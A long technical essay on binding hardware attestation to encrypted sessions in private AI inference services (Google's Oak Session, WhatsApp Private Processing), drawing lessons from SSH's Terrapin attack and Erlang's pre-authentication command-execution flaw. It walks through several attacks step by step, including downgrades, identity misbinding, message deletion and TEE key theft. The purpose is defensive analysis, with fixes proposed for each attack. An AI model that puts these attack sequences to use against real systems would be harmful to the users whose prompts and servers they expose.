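The Low rating is reasonable for a weakness with no known exploit, but the gap could still be harmful. The Terrapin attack exploited a partial transcript in SSH, a protocol that people had used for decades to log in to remote computers. Two invented examples show what an attacker might do with such a gap. They use a simplified protocol with Oak Session's message order, and neither is a demonstrated attack on Google's service.

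### Worked example: a downgrade

In this example the phone accepts two types of attestation. "Full" evidence contains measurements of the firmware, the operating system and the application. "Basic" evidence covers only the firmware, and the phone accepts it because some older servers can't produce anything else. The phone sends a list of the types it accepts, and the server uses the fullest type on the list.

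One server still runs an old release of the application. The release is genuine, but a bug makes it write every prompt to a log outside the TEE, where the operator can read it. Full evidence would contain the old release's hash, and the phone would refuse to connect. An attacker who works for the operator and controls the load balancer can prevent that:

1. The phone sends the list "full, basic". The attacker deletes "full" and forwards the rest.
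2. The server receives the list "basic" and returns basic evidence, which contains its binding key.
3. The phone and server perform the Noise handshake. The attacker forwards these messages unchanged, so both sides compute the same *h*.
4. The server signs *h*, and the phone verifies the signature.
5. The phone sends the prompt, the server writes it to the log, and the attacker reads it there.

The attacker changed step 1, but *h* covers only steps 3 and 4, so the existing binding doesn't prevent the attack. The attacker didn't have to forge any evidence or break any encryption.

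A full transcript would stop this attack. The phone's record starts with "full, basic" and the server's starts with "basic", so their hashes differ:

phone: *T* = Hash("full, basic" ∥ evidence ∥ phone's key ∥ server's key)

server: *T* = Hash("basic" ∥ evidence ∥ phone's key ∥ server's key)

If the server signs its own *T* in place of *h*, the phone's check fails before it sends the prompt.

The phone could also refuse basic evidence. This would require no change to the transcript, but the phone could no longer use the older servers. It is also the only one of the two defences that works against an attacker who can forge basic evidence. Without editing the list, that attacker can pose as a server that supports only the basic type and sign a transcript that matches the phone's exactly. The transcript check would pass because it tests only whether both parties saw the same messages, not whether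 the evidence is trustworthy.

The existing binding stops some downgrades. Noise computes the initial value of *h* from the name of the handshake pattern and its algorithms, so the two sides get different values if an attacker makes them use different patterns. The binding would also protect the list of attestation types if the phone sent the list inside a Noise message.

### Worked example: a splice

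A splicing attack joins parts of different protocol runs. In the simplest version, an attacker gets a real server's evidence in one run and presents it to a phone in another, while running the Noise handshake on their own machine. Oak Session's binding already defeats this, because the phone requires a signature over *h* from the binding key in the evidence, and that key never leaves the TEE.

The attacker also can't reuse a signature from the earlier run, because the phone contributes a new random key to every handshake and the new *h* won't match the old one. IETF's *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (2026) calls the general property "two-sided uniqueness", meaning that both peers contribute fresh material and neither can determine the transcript hash alone.

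A different splice can get past the binding if both sides attest and the server treats clients differently. Suppose a service keeps a prompt history for each device and identifies each device by its attestation evidence. The attacker owns a genuine phone, can make its binding key sign any value, and controls the load balancer between the victim and the server.

1. The attacker starts a session with the server, presents the evidence of their own phone and receives the server's evidence.
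2. The victim's phone tries to start a session too. The attacker keeps its attestation request and answers with the server's evidence from the other session.
3. The victim's phone sends its Diffie-Hellman key. The attacker passes it to the server as the next message of the session from step 1.
4. The server returns its own Diffie-Hellman key and a signature over *h*. The attacker forwards both, and the victim's phone accepts them.
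5. The victim's phone signs *h*. The attacker discards this signature and has their own phone sign the same *h*. They can compute it because every value in *h* has crossed the network in the clear or as ciphertext.
6. The server accepts the attacker's signature. The victim's phone sends its prompt, and the server saves it in the attacker's history.

The attacker can't decrypt the prompt in transit, since only the victim's phone and the server have the keys. But the attacker can get the prompt by opening a new session the next day and asking for their own history. Cryptographers call this identity misbinding, where both sides hold the same keys but disagree about who is at the other end.

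With a full transcript, the victim's record contains evidence from the victim's phone, and the server's contains evidence from the attacker's. The server's signature in step 4 therefore fails the victim's check, and the victim's phone never sends the prompt. Having the server sign *h* together with the client's binding key is a smaller change that would also work here, because the victim's phone would detect that the server had the wrong key. But it would not protect the list in the downgrade example, so designers who patch one field at a time have to anticipate every field that might matter.

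An attacker would gain much less from the same splice against a service that treats all clients alike. If only the server attests and it keeps nothing after the session, the victim still gets a private session with the right program. Private AI Compute's 2025 design keeps no user data between sessions, so it has no obvious equivalent of the history in this example. The risk is greater for a service that uses Oak Session and has user accounts.

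### The check that succeeds with nothing to check

Both examples assume that the phone has verified some evidence. The auditors also examined what Oak Session would do if the phone had not verified any. The function verify_session_binding() takes three main inputs: the attestation results, the bindings that the other side sent, and *h*. For each successful result, the function looks for the matching binding and checks its signature over *h*, and it returns an error if the binding is missing or wrong. It skips all other results. If it reaches the end of the list without an error, it returns success.

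The function returns success if the list is empty or if every result on it is a failure. In either case it has verified no signature, so the other party to an NN handshake could be anyone.

Anderson and colleagues called the function "a bit fragile", which seems fair because it is safe only if other code stops the session whenever attestation fails, and that code may contain mistakes.

Such mistakes are easy to make during development. An early attestation handler that Chromium's developers wrote in 2025 sent an empty request and accepted any response as valid. Comments in the code mark it as a placeholder, so it doesn't show a flaw in a finished product. But if a developer forgot to replace a placeholder like this, a later check that requires verified evidence would fail the first time anyone ran the program, exposing the mistake.

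A function "fails closed" if it refuses whenever it lacks proof that it should accept. The auditors suggested making the function fail whenever it has verified no bindings. This covers the case they described, but Oak Session also supports several attestations in one session, each with its own binding key. If one attestation succeeds and another fails, the function checks the binding for the successful one and skips the other. The suggested repair would not catch this, because the function would have verified one binding.

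Before the connection begins, a stricter version would fix the list of attestations that the application requires. It would then require each one to succeed and have a valid binding. The table compares the three versions for an application that requires two attestations.

| Attestation results | Function as audited | Fails if it verified no binding | Requires both attestations |
|---|---|---|---|
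| None | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Both failed | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| One succeeded with a valid binding, one failed | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Both succeeded, one binding missing | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Both succeeded with valid bindings | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The third row follows from the printed code of this one function. Oak Session may enforce the application's requirements elsewhere, in which case the function never receives such a mixture.

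The auditors found that several functions in other parts of the library also assumed their inputs were valid at a given stage and did not fail safely by default. Chromium's client for the same service is stricter. In 2025 tests, its developers checked that it refuses to encrypt or decrypt before the handshake finishes, and that it rejects a server's handshake response containing unexpected data.

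### Recording and confirming the whole exchange

Failing closed ensures that the phone has checked a binding, and a full transcript ensures that the binding covers everything that mattered. To build one, both sides start with a hash of the protocol's name and add every message in order, including the attestation request and response:

entry = version ∥ sender's role ∥ message type ∥ length ∥ contents

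new *T* = Hash(old *T* ∥ entry)

The fields before the contents have fixed sizes, so there is only one way to divide an entry into its parts.

The audit report includes an example of the ambiguity caused by joining values without recording their lengths. To identify a set of signing keys in its log of approved programs, Google joined three values with spaces and hashed the result. Suppose two sets have the address "david". If one has the configuration "alice bob" and the key name "charlie", and the other has the configuration "alice" and the key name "bob charlie", both become "david alice bob charlie" and would have the same hash. The auditors thought the impact there was minimal, but in a transcript, the same ambiguity could let two sides interpret a conversation differently and still agree on its hash.

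The hash should include the message type so that an attacker cannot present an attestation message as a handshake message with the same bytes. It should also include the version number, because an attacker could otherwise change it and make both sides follow older, weaker rules.

Including the sender's role in the signed data prevents reflection, in which an attacker sends a party's own messages back to it. Suppose two servers run the same program and each requires evidence from the other. An attacker connects to one of them and presents that server's evidence, copied from an earlier session. The server signs *h*, and the attacker returns the signature as their own. The signature verifies because the key in the evidence did sign the right hash. If the signed data included the word "server", the attacker could not pass the signature off as a client's. Oak Session's usage string could serve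 this purpose if it differs between the two sides.

Each side should also hash the exact bytes it sent or received. Oak Session uses Protocol Buffers, Google's format for structured messages, which allows more than one encoding of the same content. If either side decoded a message and encoded it again before hashing, two honest sides could compute different hashes.

The two sides then need to confirm *T* before they exchange any data. They can use Noise's prologue, an optional field that both sides add to *h* before the first handshake message. By then the phone has both attestation messages. If the phone and the server each put their *T* in the prologue, the existing signature over *h* also covers the attestation phase. This doesn't modify Noise, so its designers' proofs still apply, and the phone doesn't have to wait for an extra message.

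The server also needs confirmation from the phone. If the phone attests, its signature in step 5 provides this. Otherwise, the phone can send a checksum of *T* keyed with the session's secret, much as TLS does in its Finished message. The server should wait for this confirmation before it processes a prompt, and the phone should wait for the server's signature before it sends one. Chromium's early client already queued requests until the handshake finished.

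Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) recommends that developers perform attestation over a value derived from the handshake transcript. Oak Session's binding key achieves much of the same effect with less overhead. With either method, the transcript must include the messages sent before the handshake.

The change would be awkward to introduce gradually. During the transition, servers would have to support old phones that use the shorter transcript, and an attacker could try to make a new phone look like an old one. New phones would therefore have to refuse the old version, so Google would need to update all its servers first.

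Anderson and colleagues understood in November 2025 that Google was "actively working on designing a fix". Google's reply in the same report addresses the memory and timing findings but not the transcript. A month later, Gonzalez and Kolga still described a signature over the Noise handshake hash and mentioned no wider transcript, so it is unclear whether Google has finished the fix. Until then, developers can prevent the downgrade described above by configuring both ends to use one type of attestation and refuse all others.

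## Two attacks on SSH that show what early messages and a partial transcript allow

More than 15 million servers on the open internet accept remote logins over SSH. The protocol has no attestation, but it has had weaknesses similar to Oak Session's. Its handshake hash omits some messages, and some servers accept data too early. The Oak Session audit described no working attack that uses either weakness, but researchers have demonstrated such attacks on SSH. One, called Terrapin, lets an attacker delete encrypted messages without either side noticing. Another lets an attacker run commands on a server before logging in.

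### A handshake hash with gaps

An SSH connection starts without encryption. Each side sends a line of text with its software version, then a KEXINIT message that lists the algorithms it supports. The two sides perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, and the server signs a hash of the handshake. Each side then sends NEWKEYS, which announces that it will encrypt everything that follows. Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk (2023), in *Terrapin Attack*, write the hash as

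*H* = Hash(versions ∥ KEXINIT messages ∥ server's long-term key ∥ Diffie-Hellman values ∥ shared secret)

*H* covers both algorithm lists, so an attacker can't edit them unnoticed, but it leaves out messages that seem unimportant, such as IGNORE. Either side may send an IGNORE message at any time as filler to confuse anyone studying the traffic, and the receiver must discard it.

The receiver still counts it. Each side keeps separate counts of the messages it has sent and received, both starting from 0. Neither side transmits these counts. Once encryption begins, the sender includes its current count in a keyed checksum on each message, and the receiver verifies the checksum using its own count. If an attacker deletes or reorders messages, the counts disagree and the check fails.

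SSH's original design did not reset the message counters when encryption began, so an unprotected message could change the sequence number that a client expected for an encrypted one.

### One message in, one message out

The Terrapin attack, catalogued as CVE-2023-48795, requires an attacker who can alter traffic between the client and the server. Miller (2025), in *SSH Strict KEX extension*, lists the counters for an attack on messages from the server to the client:

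| Message | Server's number | Number the client expects |
|---|---|---|
| KEXINIT | 0 | 0 |
| IGNORE, inserted by the attacker | None | 1 |
| Server's Diffie-Hellman value and signature | 1 | 2 |
| NEWKEYS | 2 | 3 |
| EXT_INFO, encrypted; the attacker deletes it | 3 | Never arrives |
| SERVICE_ACCEPT, encrypted | 4 | 4 |

The inserted message makes the client's count one too high. Neither side notices, because nothing checks the numbers before encryption begins and *H* does not cover IGNORE. The server then sends EXT_INFO, its first encrypted message, and the attacker removes it. SERVICE_ACCEPT arrives next with a checksum for number 4, which is the number the client expects, so the client accepts it. To delete more messages, the attacker inserts the same number of extra ones beforehand. The attacker never learns a key and only needs to know the deleted messages' lengths, which are often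 predictable.

This attack required both a partial transcript and message counters that do not reset when encryption begins. IPsec, another encryption protocol, also signs only part of its handshake, but it resets its counters at that point. Noise does too, so the messages missing from Oak Session's transcript should not allow a Terrapin-style deletion.

Earlier security proofs for SSH missed the problem because they covered only the encrypted channel and assumed that both counters were 0 when encryption began. The flaw lay in the counter values that the handshake passed to the channel. Oak Session's reliance on the proofs for Noise carries a similar risk.

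### Which connections were exposed

Whether the deletion succeeds depends on how the two sides encrypt and authenticate messages. Bäumer and colleagues scanned the internet in October 2023 and recorded which mode each server listed first:

| Mode | Does the deletion work? | Servers listing it first |
|---|---|---|
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | Yes, if the attacker knows the message length | 57.64% |
| CTR, encrypt-then-MAC | The checksum passes, but all later messages decrypt to nonsense | 5.46% |
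| CBC, encrypt-then-MAC | Sometimes | 0.09% |
| CTR or CBC, encrypt-and-MAC | No | 28.51% |
| AES-GCM | No | 8.04% |

SSH's version of ChaCha20-Poly1305 uses the message number and no other state from earlier messages, so once the sender's and receiver's numbers match, every message after the deletion decrypts correctly. AES-GCM uses a separate counter whose starting value comes from the session keys, and an attacker can't change that counter during the handshake.

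In "encrypt-then-MAC" modes, the checksum (the MAC) covers the encrypted text, which the attacker has left intact. With CBC, the deletion garbles only the first block of the next message, and the client may ignore the damaged message. In 10,000 trials, the best version of the attack succeeded 83.83% of the time against the client PuTTY and 0.74% against OpenSSH. "Encrypt-and-MAC" modes compute the checksum over the original text, so the check fails when the decrypted text is garbled.

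A mode that resists Terrapin may still be weak against a stronger attacker. In *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH*, Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann (2026) found that only AES-GCM remained secure in all their models, including one where the attacker chooses the text the sender encrypts. CBC with encrypt-and-MAC failed in that model.

In the 2023 scan, 71.6% of servers supported at least one affected mode and 63.2% listed one first. These figures give only a rough measure of exposure, because the client's order of preference decides the mode and the scan covered only servers. By January 2024, more than 3.4 million servers had a fix, or about 22% of the number found in October.

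### What the attacker gains

Terrapin lets an attacker delete messages only from the start of the encrypted channel, and most of those are essential. For example, if the attacker deletes SERVICE_ACCEPT, the client never starts to log in and the connection stalls. In practice, the only message the attacker can delete without breaking the connection is EXT_INFO, an optional message that announces extra features.

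Without EXT_INFO, the client may sign its login with an older algorithm. Miller doubts that this matters much, because the signature still travels inside the encrypted channel. The deletion can also switch off an OpenSSH feature that disguises the timing of keystrokes. That timing can help an eavesdropper guess a password. The attacker cannot read the session or change the contents of its messages. The flaw has a severity score of 5.9 out of 10.

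Bugs in particular programs made the consequences worse. AsyncSSH, an SSH library for Python, accepted a login request during the unencrypted handshake and saved it for later. An attacker with an account on the same server could insert a request with their own username and password, then delete one of the client's encrypted messages to correct the message count. The server logged the victim in to the attacker's account, where the attacker could read everything the victim typed. The invented splice against Oak Session's message order had a similar result.

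### Strict key exchange

OpenSSH's developers responded with an extension called strict key exchange. It resets the counters to 0 after every NEWKEYS message and makes each side close the connection if it receives an unnecessary message during the first handshake. An inserted IGNORE message therefore ends the connection, and the reset removes any change to the earlier count when encryption starts.

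Both sides have to support the extension, because a client that resets its counters can't communicate with a server that doesn't. Each side announces its support by adding a name to its list of algorithms in KEXINIT. An attacker can't remove the name, because *H* covers the list. But a patched client's connection to an unpatched server is still vulnerable, according to the researchers' website, Terrapin Attack. An administrator who controls only one end can disable the affected modes there instead.

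Bäumer and colleagues also proposed a full-transcript checksum like the one in TLS. This would be harder to add to SSH, where both sides may send messages at once and so record them in different orders. In *SSH*, his slides for an IETF meeting, Miller conceded that strict key exchange gives a weaker guarantee. Some programs might overlook extra data that an attacker appends to a permitted message, whereas a full transcript would expose it. He still considered strict key exchange a complete fix for Terrapin, and its simplicity helped developers release it quickly. By February 2024, 28 of the 33 vendors the researchers contacted had published patches.

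Many of those patches were incomplete. *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten servers that claimed to support the extension and found that seven broke its rules. One of them, Tectia SSH, still accepted login requests during the handshake, so an attacker could again log a victim in to the attacker's account. The incomplete patch had made this easier, because the counters now went back to 0 and the attacker could insert a request without having to delete anything afterwards.

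### Commands before login in Erlang's SSH server

The same tests uncovered a worse flaw in the SSH server of Erlang/OTP, a set of programming libraries common in telecommunications equipment. An SSH client normally completes the handshake, logs in, and only then opens a "channel" through which it can run commands. The Erlang/OTP server accepted channel messages during the handshake.

The researchers had built a program that sends a server messages in many different orders and works out its internal states from the replies. If a server ignores a misplaced message, its state stays the same. Erlang's state changed when the program sent a message to open a channel, and changed back when it sent one to close the channel, which suggested that the server was acting on both. The researchers then tried an attack:

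1. The attacker connects as an ordinary client and exchanges KEXINIT messages with the server.
2. The attacker sends a request to open a channel, followed by a request to execute some code.
3. The attacker completes the handshake normally.
4. The server returns the output of the code, although the attacker has never supplied a password or key.

The public advisory, *CVE-2025-32433* (Bäumer, 2025), estimated the flaw's severity at 10.0, the maximum. The attacker's code runs with the SSH server's privileges, so if the server has administrator privileges, the attacker controls the whole machine. The advisory told users to update to a corrected release or block access with a firewall. Attackers have since used the flaw. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-32433* reproduces the flaw's entry in a US government catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

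A full transcript would not have prevented this attack, because the attacker was the client and had the same record of the conversation as the server. In Terrapin, the attacker had to deceive two honest parties whose records differed.

Early attestation data in Oak Session can fill a server's memory, but the flaw in Erlang's SSH server was more serious because the server ran commands sent in early messages. A similar flaw in a model server could let a stranger run code inside the TEE and read other people's prompts there. The attestation evidence would probably still look correct, because the hardware would have measured the approved program before the attacker's code arrived.

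### Rejecting every message that is out of place

A server can avoid Erlang's mistake by keeping a list of permitted messages for each stage of the connection and closing the connection when anything else arrives. For an attested server with Oak Session's message order, the lists could be as short as this:

| Stage | Only message accepted | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | Attestation request | Evidence sent |
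| Evidence sent | Client's Diffie-Hellman key | Keys agreed |
| Keys agreed | Client's confirmation of the transcript | Open |
| Open | Encrypted prompt | Open |

Some SSH developers instead wrote lists of forbidden messages. SSH identifies a message's type by one byte, which allows 256 values, and Bäumer and colleagues found only 43 in active use. A developer who forbids IGNORE and a few others can easily forget the rest. For example, LANCOM's server correctly closed the connection when it received IGNORE, but it replied to messages of unknown types and continued.

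The server must also wait for the client's NEWKEYS before moving to the next stage and relaxing its rules. Dropbear and TinySSH relaxed theirs after sending their own NEWKEYS, while the client's messages were still unencrypted. Miller's draft adds that a server should accept each permitted message only as many times as the handshake requires.

### Letting the compiler check the order

In some programming languages, developers can make the compiler enforce part of this rule by giving each stage its own type, with only the operations valid at that stage. In the table's example, a connection of type "Connected" would have a function that handles an attestation request and returns a connection of type "Evidence sent". Only the type "Open" would have a function for reading prompts.

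The old value must also become unusable, or a program could go back and repeat a step. In the Rust language, a function can "consume" a value, after which the compiler rejects any further use of it. hiss, a Rust library for Noise, works this way, so a program that skips a handshake message or tries to send data before the handshake finishes does not compile. The older library snow uses one type for every stage of the handshake, so the compiler accepts calls in any order. hiss is at an early stage and has had no independent audit.

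The compiler checks the order of calls in the program, but not the messages that others send to it, so the program still has to check each incoming message as it runs and reject the wrong ones. If a developer writes a command handler that doesn't require a logged-in connection as its input, the compiler won't catch Erlang's mistake.

Types also can't correct a bad protocol. The SSH standard required programs to accept IGNORE at any time, so a developer who followed it would have given every stage a function for IGNORE, and Terrapin would still have worked. Nor can types establish whom to trust. According to the hiss documentation, a completed handshake proves only that the other side holds some private key, so an application that doesn't check that key has "an encrypted channel to a stranger".

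Developers therefore also need to test how their server handles forbidden messages. Many who adopted strict key exchange struggled to run such tests because their own software would not send forbidden messages. Bäumer and colleagues' program can send 94 types of message. A normal handshake in their tests had four client messages, which leaves five places to insert another, so trying every type in every place takes only 94 × 5 = 470 runs. The researchers also included every pair of insertions, which brought the total to about 133,000 sequences, but their program could skip most of those once a server had closed the connection. In a timed run with a slightly smaller set of messages, it finished testing OpenSSH in under four minutes.

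## WhatsApp's Private Processing: replayed attestation and the client nonce

Private Processing is Meta's service for running AI features on WhatsApp messages, such as summaries of unread chats, without letting Meta read them. Like Oak Session, it authenticates a handshake with a key named in hardware-signed evidence. Before the service launched, auditors found that this evidence contained nothing from the client, so an attacker who broke into one protected machine once could keep impersonating it. Meta fixed this by adding a random value sent by the client to the evidence.

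Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* describes the design. Meta published it on 10 June 2025 and revised it on 16 March and 20 October 2026. The account of the connection below follows the October 2026 version.

### How a phone connects

When a user asks for a summary of a group chat, the phone needs an anonymous credential, a token much like the blindly signed ones in Google's service. Meta issues these tokens, and each works for a limited number of requests.

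The phone also needs the public encryption key of Meta's gateway, the server that receives requests from outside. The phone downloads this key from the network company Fastly. If Meta distributed the key itself, it could give one user a different key and use it to recognise that user's requests.

The phone then starts a TLS handshake inside Oblivious HTTP, a protocol that hides the sender's network address from the receiver:

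1. The phone puts its first TLS message and its token in an HTTP request, and encrypts the request with the gateway's key.
2. A relay run by Fastly removes the phone's IP address and forwards the request, which it cannot decrypt.
3. Meta's gateway decrypts the request, checks the token and chooses a confidential virtual machine.
4. The gateway passes the TLS message to that machine, which continues the handshake. Later messages follow the same route in both directions.

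The gateway can see the opening handshake messages but not the prompt, because the phone encrypts the prompt with keys from the TLS handshake. The TLS connection ends at the orchestrator, which forwards the prompt over further attested connections to the machines that run the models and checks their attestation evidence on the phone's behalf.

### A certificate that carries evidence

The connection uses RA-TLS, the design that puts evidence in an extension field of a TLS certificate. For each request, a program inside the TEE called the attestation agent generates a new key pair. It then assembles a bundle with three kinds of content:

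- a nonce, copied from the phone's ClientHello
- AMD's certificates for the key that will sign the evidence
- transparency proofs, in which Cloudflare confirms that it has logged the hashes of the software

The agent asks AMD's security processor for a signed report. This contains the measurements, the firmware versions, the machine's settings and the following report data:

report data = hash(public key), hash(bundle)

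Finally, the agent puts the report and the bundle into a certificate for the new public key and signs the certificate with the matching private key.

A self-signed certificate proves very little, since anyone can make one. The assurance comes instead from AMD's signature on the evidence and from the handshake signature. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Security and Privacy Assessment* that Meta chose self-signed certificates because an ordinary TLS library can process them with only a custom validation step.

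Before sending any data, the phone makes these checks:

| Check | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The certificate is well formed, and its signature matches its public key | The certificate is intact |
| AMD's root key leads to the key that signed the report | A genuine AMD processor signed the evidence |
| The firmware versions and settings meet the app's policy | The machine has the required patches and protections |
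| The report contains the hash of the certificate's public key | The evidence belongs to the key that signs this handshake |
| The nonce matches the one the phone sent | The evidence is new |
| The transparency proofs are valid, recent and of the expected type | Cloudflare has logged this software for this kind of machine |
| The revocation list does not name the software | Meta has not withdrawn it |

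The app contains AMD's root key, the minimum firmware versions and Cloudflare's public key. It doesn't contain the expected software hashes, so Meta can update its servers every week without updating every phone. The phone accepts any hash that Cloudflare has signed for an orchestrator. Meta could log a malicious program and run it, but researchers could find the record in the public log.

### The Trail of Bits review

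Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the service before launch. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review between 3 and 28 February 2025, with access to the source code and the deployed machines. They returned in April and May to check Meta's fixes. The final report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), is dated 26 August 2025. Trail of Bits published an article about the lessons in April 2026.

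Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), the company's public listing, counts 28 issues: 8 of high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. Four of them concern the link between evidence and session:

| Issue | Severity | Difficulty of attack | Status after the fix review |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOB-WAPI-7: evidence has no guarantee of freshness | High | High | Resolved |
| TOB-WAPI-8: client does not check the patch level against AMD's certificate | High | High | Resolved |
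| TOB-WAPI-10: evidence is not tied to Meta's machines | High | Medium | Partially resolved |
| TOB-WAPI-11: TLS 1.2 and permissive ciphers | Informational | Not applicable | Resolved |

### From one theft to a lasting false server

At the time of the review, the TEE generated a key pair when it started and used that pair until it restarted. The report data contained a hash of the public key but nothing from the client, so the same certificate worked for any number of phones.

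Hess and colleagues describe how Meta engineers could exploit this if they could change the company's network configuration but had no physical access to the production machines:

1. The engineers buy an AMD processor and start the genuine orchestrator software on it. The processor signs genuine evidence for that software.
2. They tamper with the computer's memory, for example with a malicious memory device, until they obtain the private key.
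3. They copy the key and the certificate to an ordinary server inside Meta's network, between the gateway and the real TEEs.
4. A phone connects. The false server presents the copied certificate and signs the handshake with the stolen key.
5. Every check passes, and the phone sends its prompt. The false server records the prompt, forwards it to a real orchestrator over a second connection, and returns the answer.

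The user receives a normal summary. After step 2, the engineers can switch off the computer they bought, because they need only the files. This makes difficult hardware attacks far more useful, because an attack is much easier to carry out once in a private laboratory than during every live session. Some of these attacks need millions of signatures, or disturb the machine so much that someone in a data centre would notice.

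The Diffie-Hellman exchange doesn't protect the phone here. The false server picks its own exponent and signs the handshake with the stolen key. Recordings of older sessions stay safe, though, because the attacker cannot use the signing key to recover exponents that the TEE has discarded.

An attacker could use the stolen certificate on a false server anywhere in the world, as Trail of Bits warns, but that server would still have to receive the phone's traffic. The phone encrypts its TLS messages to Meta's gateway, so a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network can't redirect them to a false server. The attacker needs either the gateway's private key or a position behind the gateway. This limits the attack, but the flaw still matters because Meta designed the service to withstand its own employees.

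The review also found a way to attack a machine that Meta already owned. After the hardware had measured the orchestrator's software, the orchestrator loaded a file of environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. An insider could use one of these settings to make the orchestrator load malicious code without changing the evidence. Bakos Lang and colleagues found the private key in an unencrypted file inside the virtual machine, so the malicious code could probably have stolen that as well. Meta now accepts only certain variables and restricts the characters in them. It left the key file as it was because the hardware encrypts the virtual machine's storage, but that encryption does not protect the file from code running inside the virtual machine.

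Bakos Lang and colleagues also write that replay attacks "cannot work" against the service. This is true of replaying recorded TLS traffic, but in the attack Hess and colleagues describe, the false server performs a new handshake with a stolen key and reuses only the certificate and its attestation evidence.

### What the client's random value stops

Hess and colleagues advised Meta to generate new evidence for each session and to include a nonce from the client in the hashed report data, such as client_random, the random value in the phone's ClientHello. Meta adopted client_random, and the reviewers had confirmed the fix by the end of May 2025.

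Suppose a phone sends the value 4821 (real values are 32 bytes long), and the TEE returns evidence that contains it. An attacker steals the evidence and the private key, then replays the evidence to a second phone. That phone sent 9067, so it closes the connection when it finds 4821 in the evidence. The attacker can't change 4821 to 9067, because AMD's signature covers a hash of the bundle that contains the number.

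In the October 2026 design, the agent also makes a new key pair for each request, so a stolen key affects only one session. This design requires a hardware signature for every connection, which Oak Session avoids by reusing its evidence.

Short expiry times would be a weaker alternative to the nonce. Hess and colleagues suggest limiting TLS certificates to about an hour as one of several protections against physical attacks. On its own, this limit would let a thief impersonate the TEE until the certificate expired, whereas the nonce makes evidence from one connection useless for the next.

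A nonce shows that evidence is new but doesn't show how old the software is. An attacker can start an old version with a known security hole, and the hardware will sign new evidence for it with the correct nonce. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that clients ignored the date in Cloudflare's transparency proofs, so they would have accepted old versions indefinitely. Meta introduced a 90-day limit, and Hess and colleagues later recorded a three-week limit for the virtual machine's software. According to Meta, each signature on the revocation list now expires after 24 hours.

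These limits require a reliable clock. The phone can use its own, but an orchestrator checking a model server runs on a host that may report a false time. The phone therefore sends its time with the request, and the orchestrator uses the later of the phone's time and its own.

### Why a live attacker can still forward the value

The nonce proves that the hardware signed the evidence after the phone started connecting, but not that the phone is talking directly to that hardware. An attacker behind Meta's gateway can read the phone's ClientHello, copy its random value into a new ClientHello and send that to a genuine TEE. The TEE then returns evidence containing the value the phone expects.

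Whether the attacker can use this evidence depends on what else it covers. The following table compares four designs, assuming that the attacker can forward the nonce while the phone waits:

| Evidence covers | Attacker has no TEE key | Attacker can steal the key for this session | Attacker can make a TEE sign any report data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce only | Attack works | Attack works | Attack works |
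| Public key only | Attack fails | Attack works, and the key stays useful | Attack works |
| Public key and nonce | Attack fails | Attack works for this session | Attack works |
| Public key and full handshake transcript | Attack fails | Attack fails | Attack works |

Accounts of Meta's design differ on which row applies. Critics first described a nonce alone, and the Trail of Bits article mentions only the nonce when it explains the fix. Meta's document describes a digest of the public key and a digest of the bundle containing the nonce. A diagram in that document shows the nonce separately from the bundle's digest, but AMD's signature covers the nonce either way.

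Meta's description is probably correct. Both audits found a hash of the public key in the report data before the repair, and nothing suggests that Meta removed it when it added the nonce. The critics may have relied on an earlier version of the white paper or on a simplified account.

If the evidence covered only the nonce, an attacker could put that evidence in a certificate with their own key, and the phone would accept the handshake. Because the evidence also covers the public key, the attacker must, before the phone times out, obtain the private key that the TEE has just generated.

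An attacker can therefore no longer rely on a single past theft, and has to keep a compromised machine running and forward every phone's nonce to it. The engineers in the earlier example could do this with the computer they bought, if their attack on its memory worked quickly and reliably. Researchers have since found through formal analysis that Meta's design permits relay.

Trail of Bits would prefer that the evidence cover a value derived from the handshake transcript, and cites a draft IETF scheme based on exported authenticators as an example. An attacker who ran separate handshakes with the phone and the TEE would produce two different transcripts. Even with the TEE's signing key, the attacker could not make the TEE's evidence match the phone's transcript. If the attacker forwarded the Diffie-Hellman numbers unchanged, the transcripts could match, but only the phone and the TEE would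 know the shared secret.

Bakos Lang and colleagues saw less need for this, noting that Meta's certificate format avoids an extra step to bind the evidence to the channel. Their reasoning holds as long as the private key never leaves the TEE. Trail of Bits wants a design that still protects the user after the key has leaked, which seems wise because researchers have published many attacks on this hardware.

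Neither design helps if the attacker can make the TEE sign any report data. The attacker can then get evidence that contains the correct nonce or transcript and identifies a key the attacker chose. The phone has to rely on its other checks to avoid such machines.

### A patch level that the firmware could invent

AMD releases firmware updates to fix vulnerabilities, so the phone needs to check which version a machine runs. The processor derives its attestation key from a secret inside the chip and the version numbers of its firmware. Old firmware can't normally derive the key for a newer version. AMD's certificate for each key includes the version numbers.

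The evidence also has a field for the version numbers, but the firmware fills it in. At the time of the review, WhatsApp's client checked this field against the minimum versions it required but did not compare it with AMD's certificate.

Hess and colleagues explain how an attacker could exploit this on a machine with an old bootloader. A flaw from 2021 lets the attacker load malicious firmware, which then signs evidence containing the genuine orchestrator's measurements, a TLS key chosen by the attacker and the latest version numbers. The certificate still contains the old version number, but the client doesn't check the number in the certificate. The nonce would not have stopped this attack, because malicious firmware can copy any phone's nonce into new evidence.

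The client now checks that the version numbers in the certificate match those in the evidence. Both audits found this flaw. Hess and colleagues rated its severity and difficulty as high, while Bakos Lang and colleagues rated it low risk. Much of the difference arises because Bakos Lang and colleagues combine severity and difficulty into one score.

The comparison is reliable only if old firmware cannot obtain newer keys, which is not true of some processors. By briefly disturbing the chip's power supply, a cheap attack, researchers could extract keys from AMD's Milan generation for any firmware version, including future ones. An attacker with such a key can present a certificate that matches the latest patches.

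### Restricting evidence to listed machines

Some extracted attestation keys are freely available online. AMD still issues seven-year certificates for them, and Bakos Lang and colleagues note that AMD has no way to revoke an individual processor's certificate. At the time of the review, WhatsApp's client accepted evidence from any suitable AMD processor, whoever owned it.

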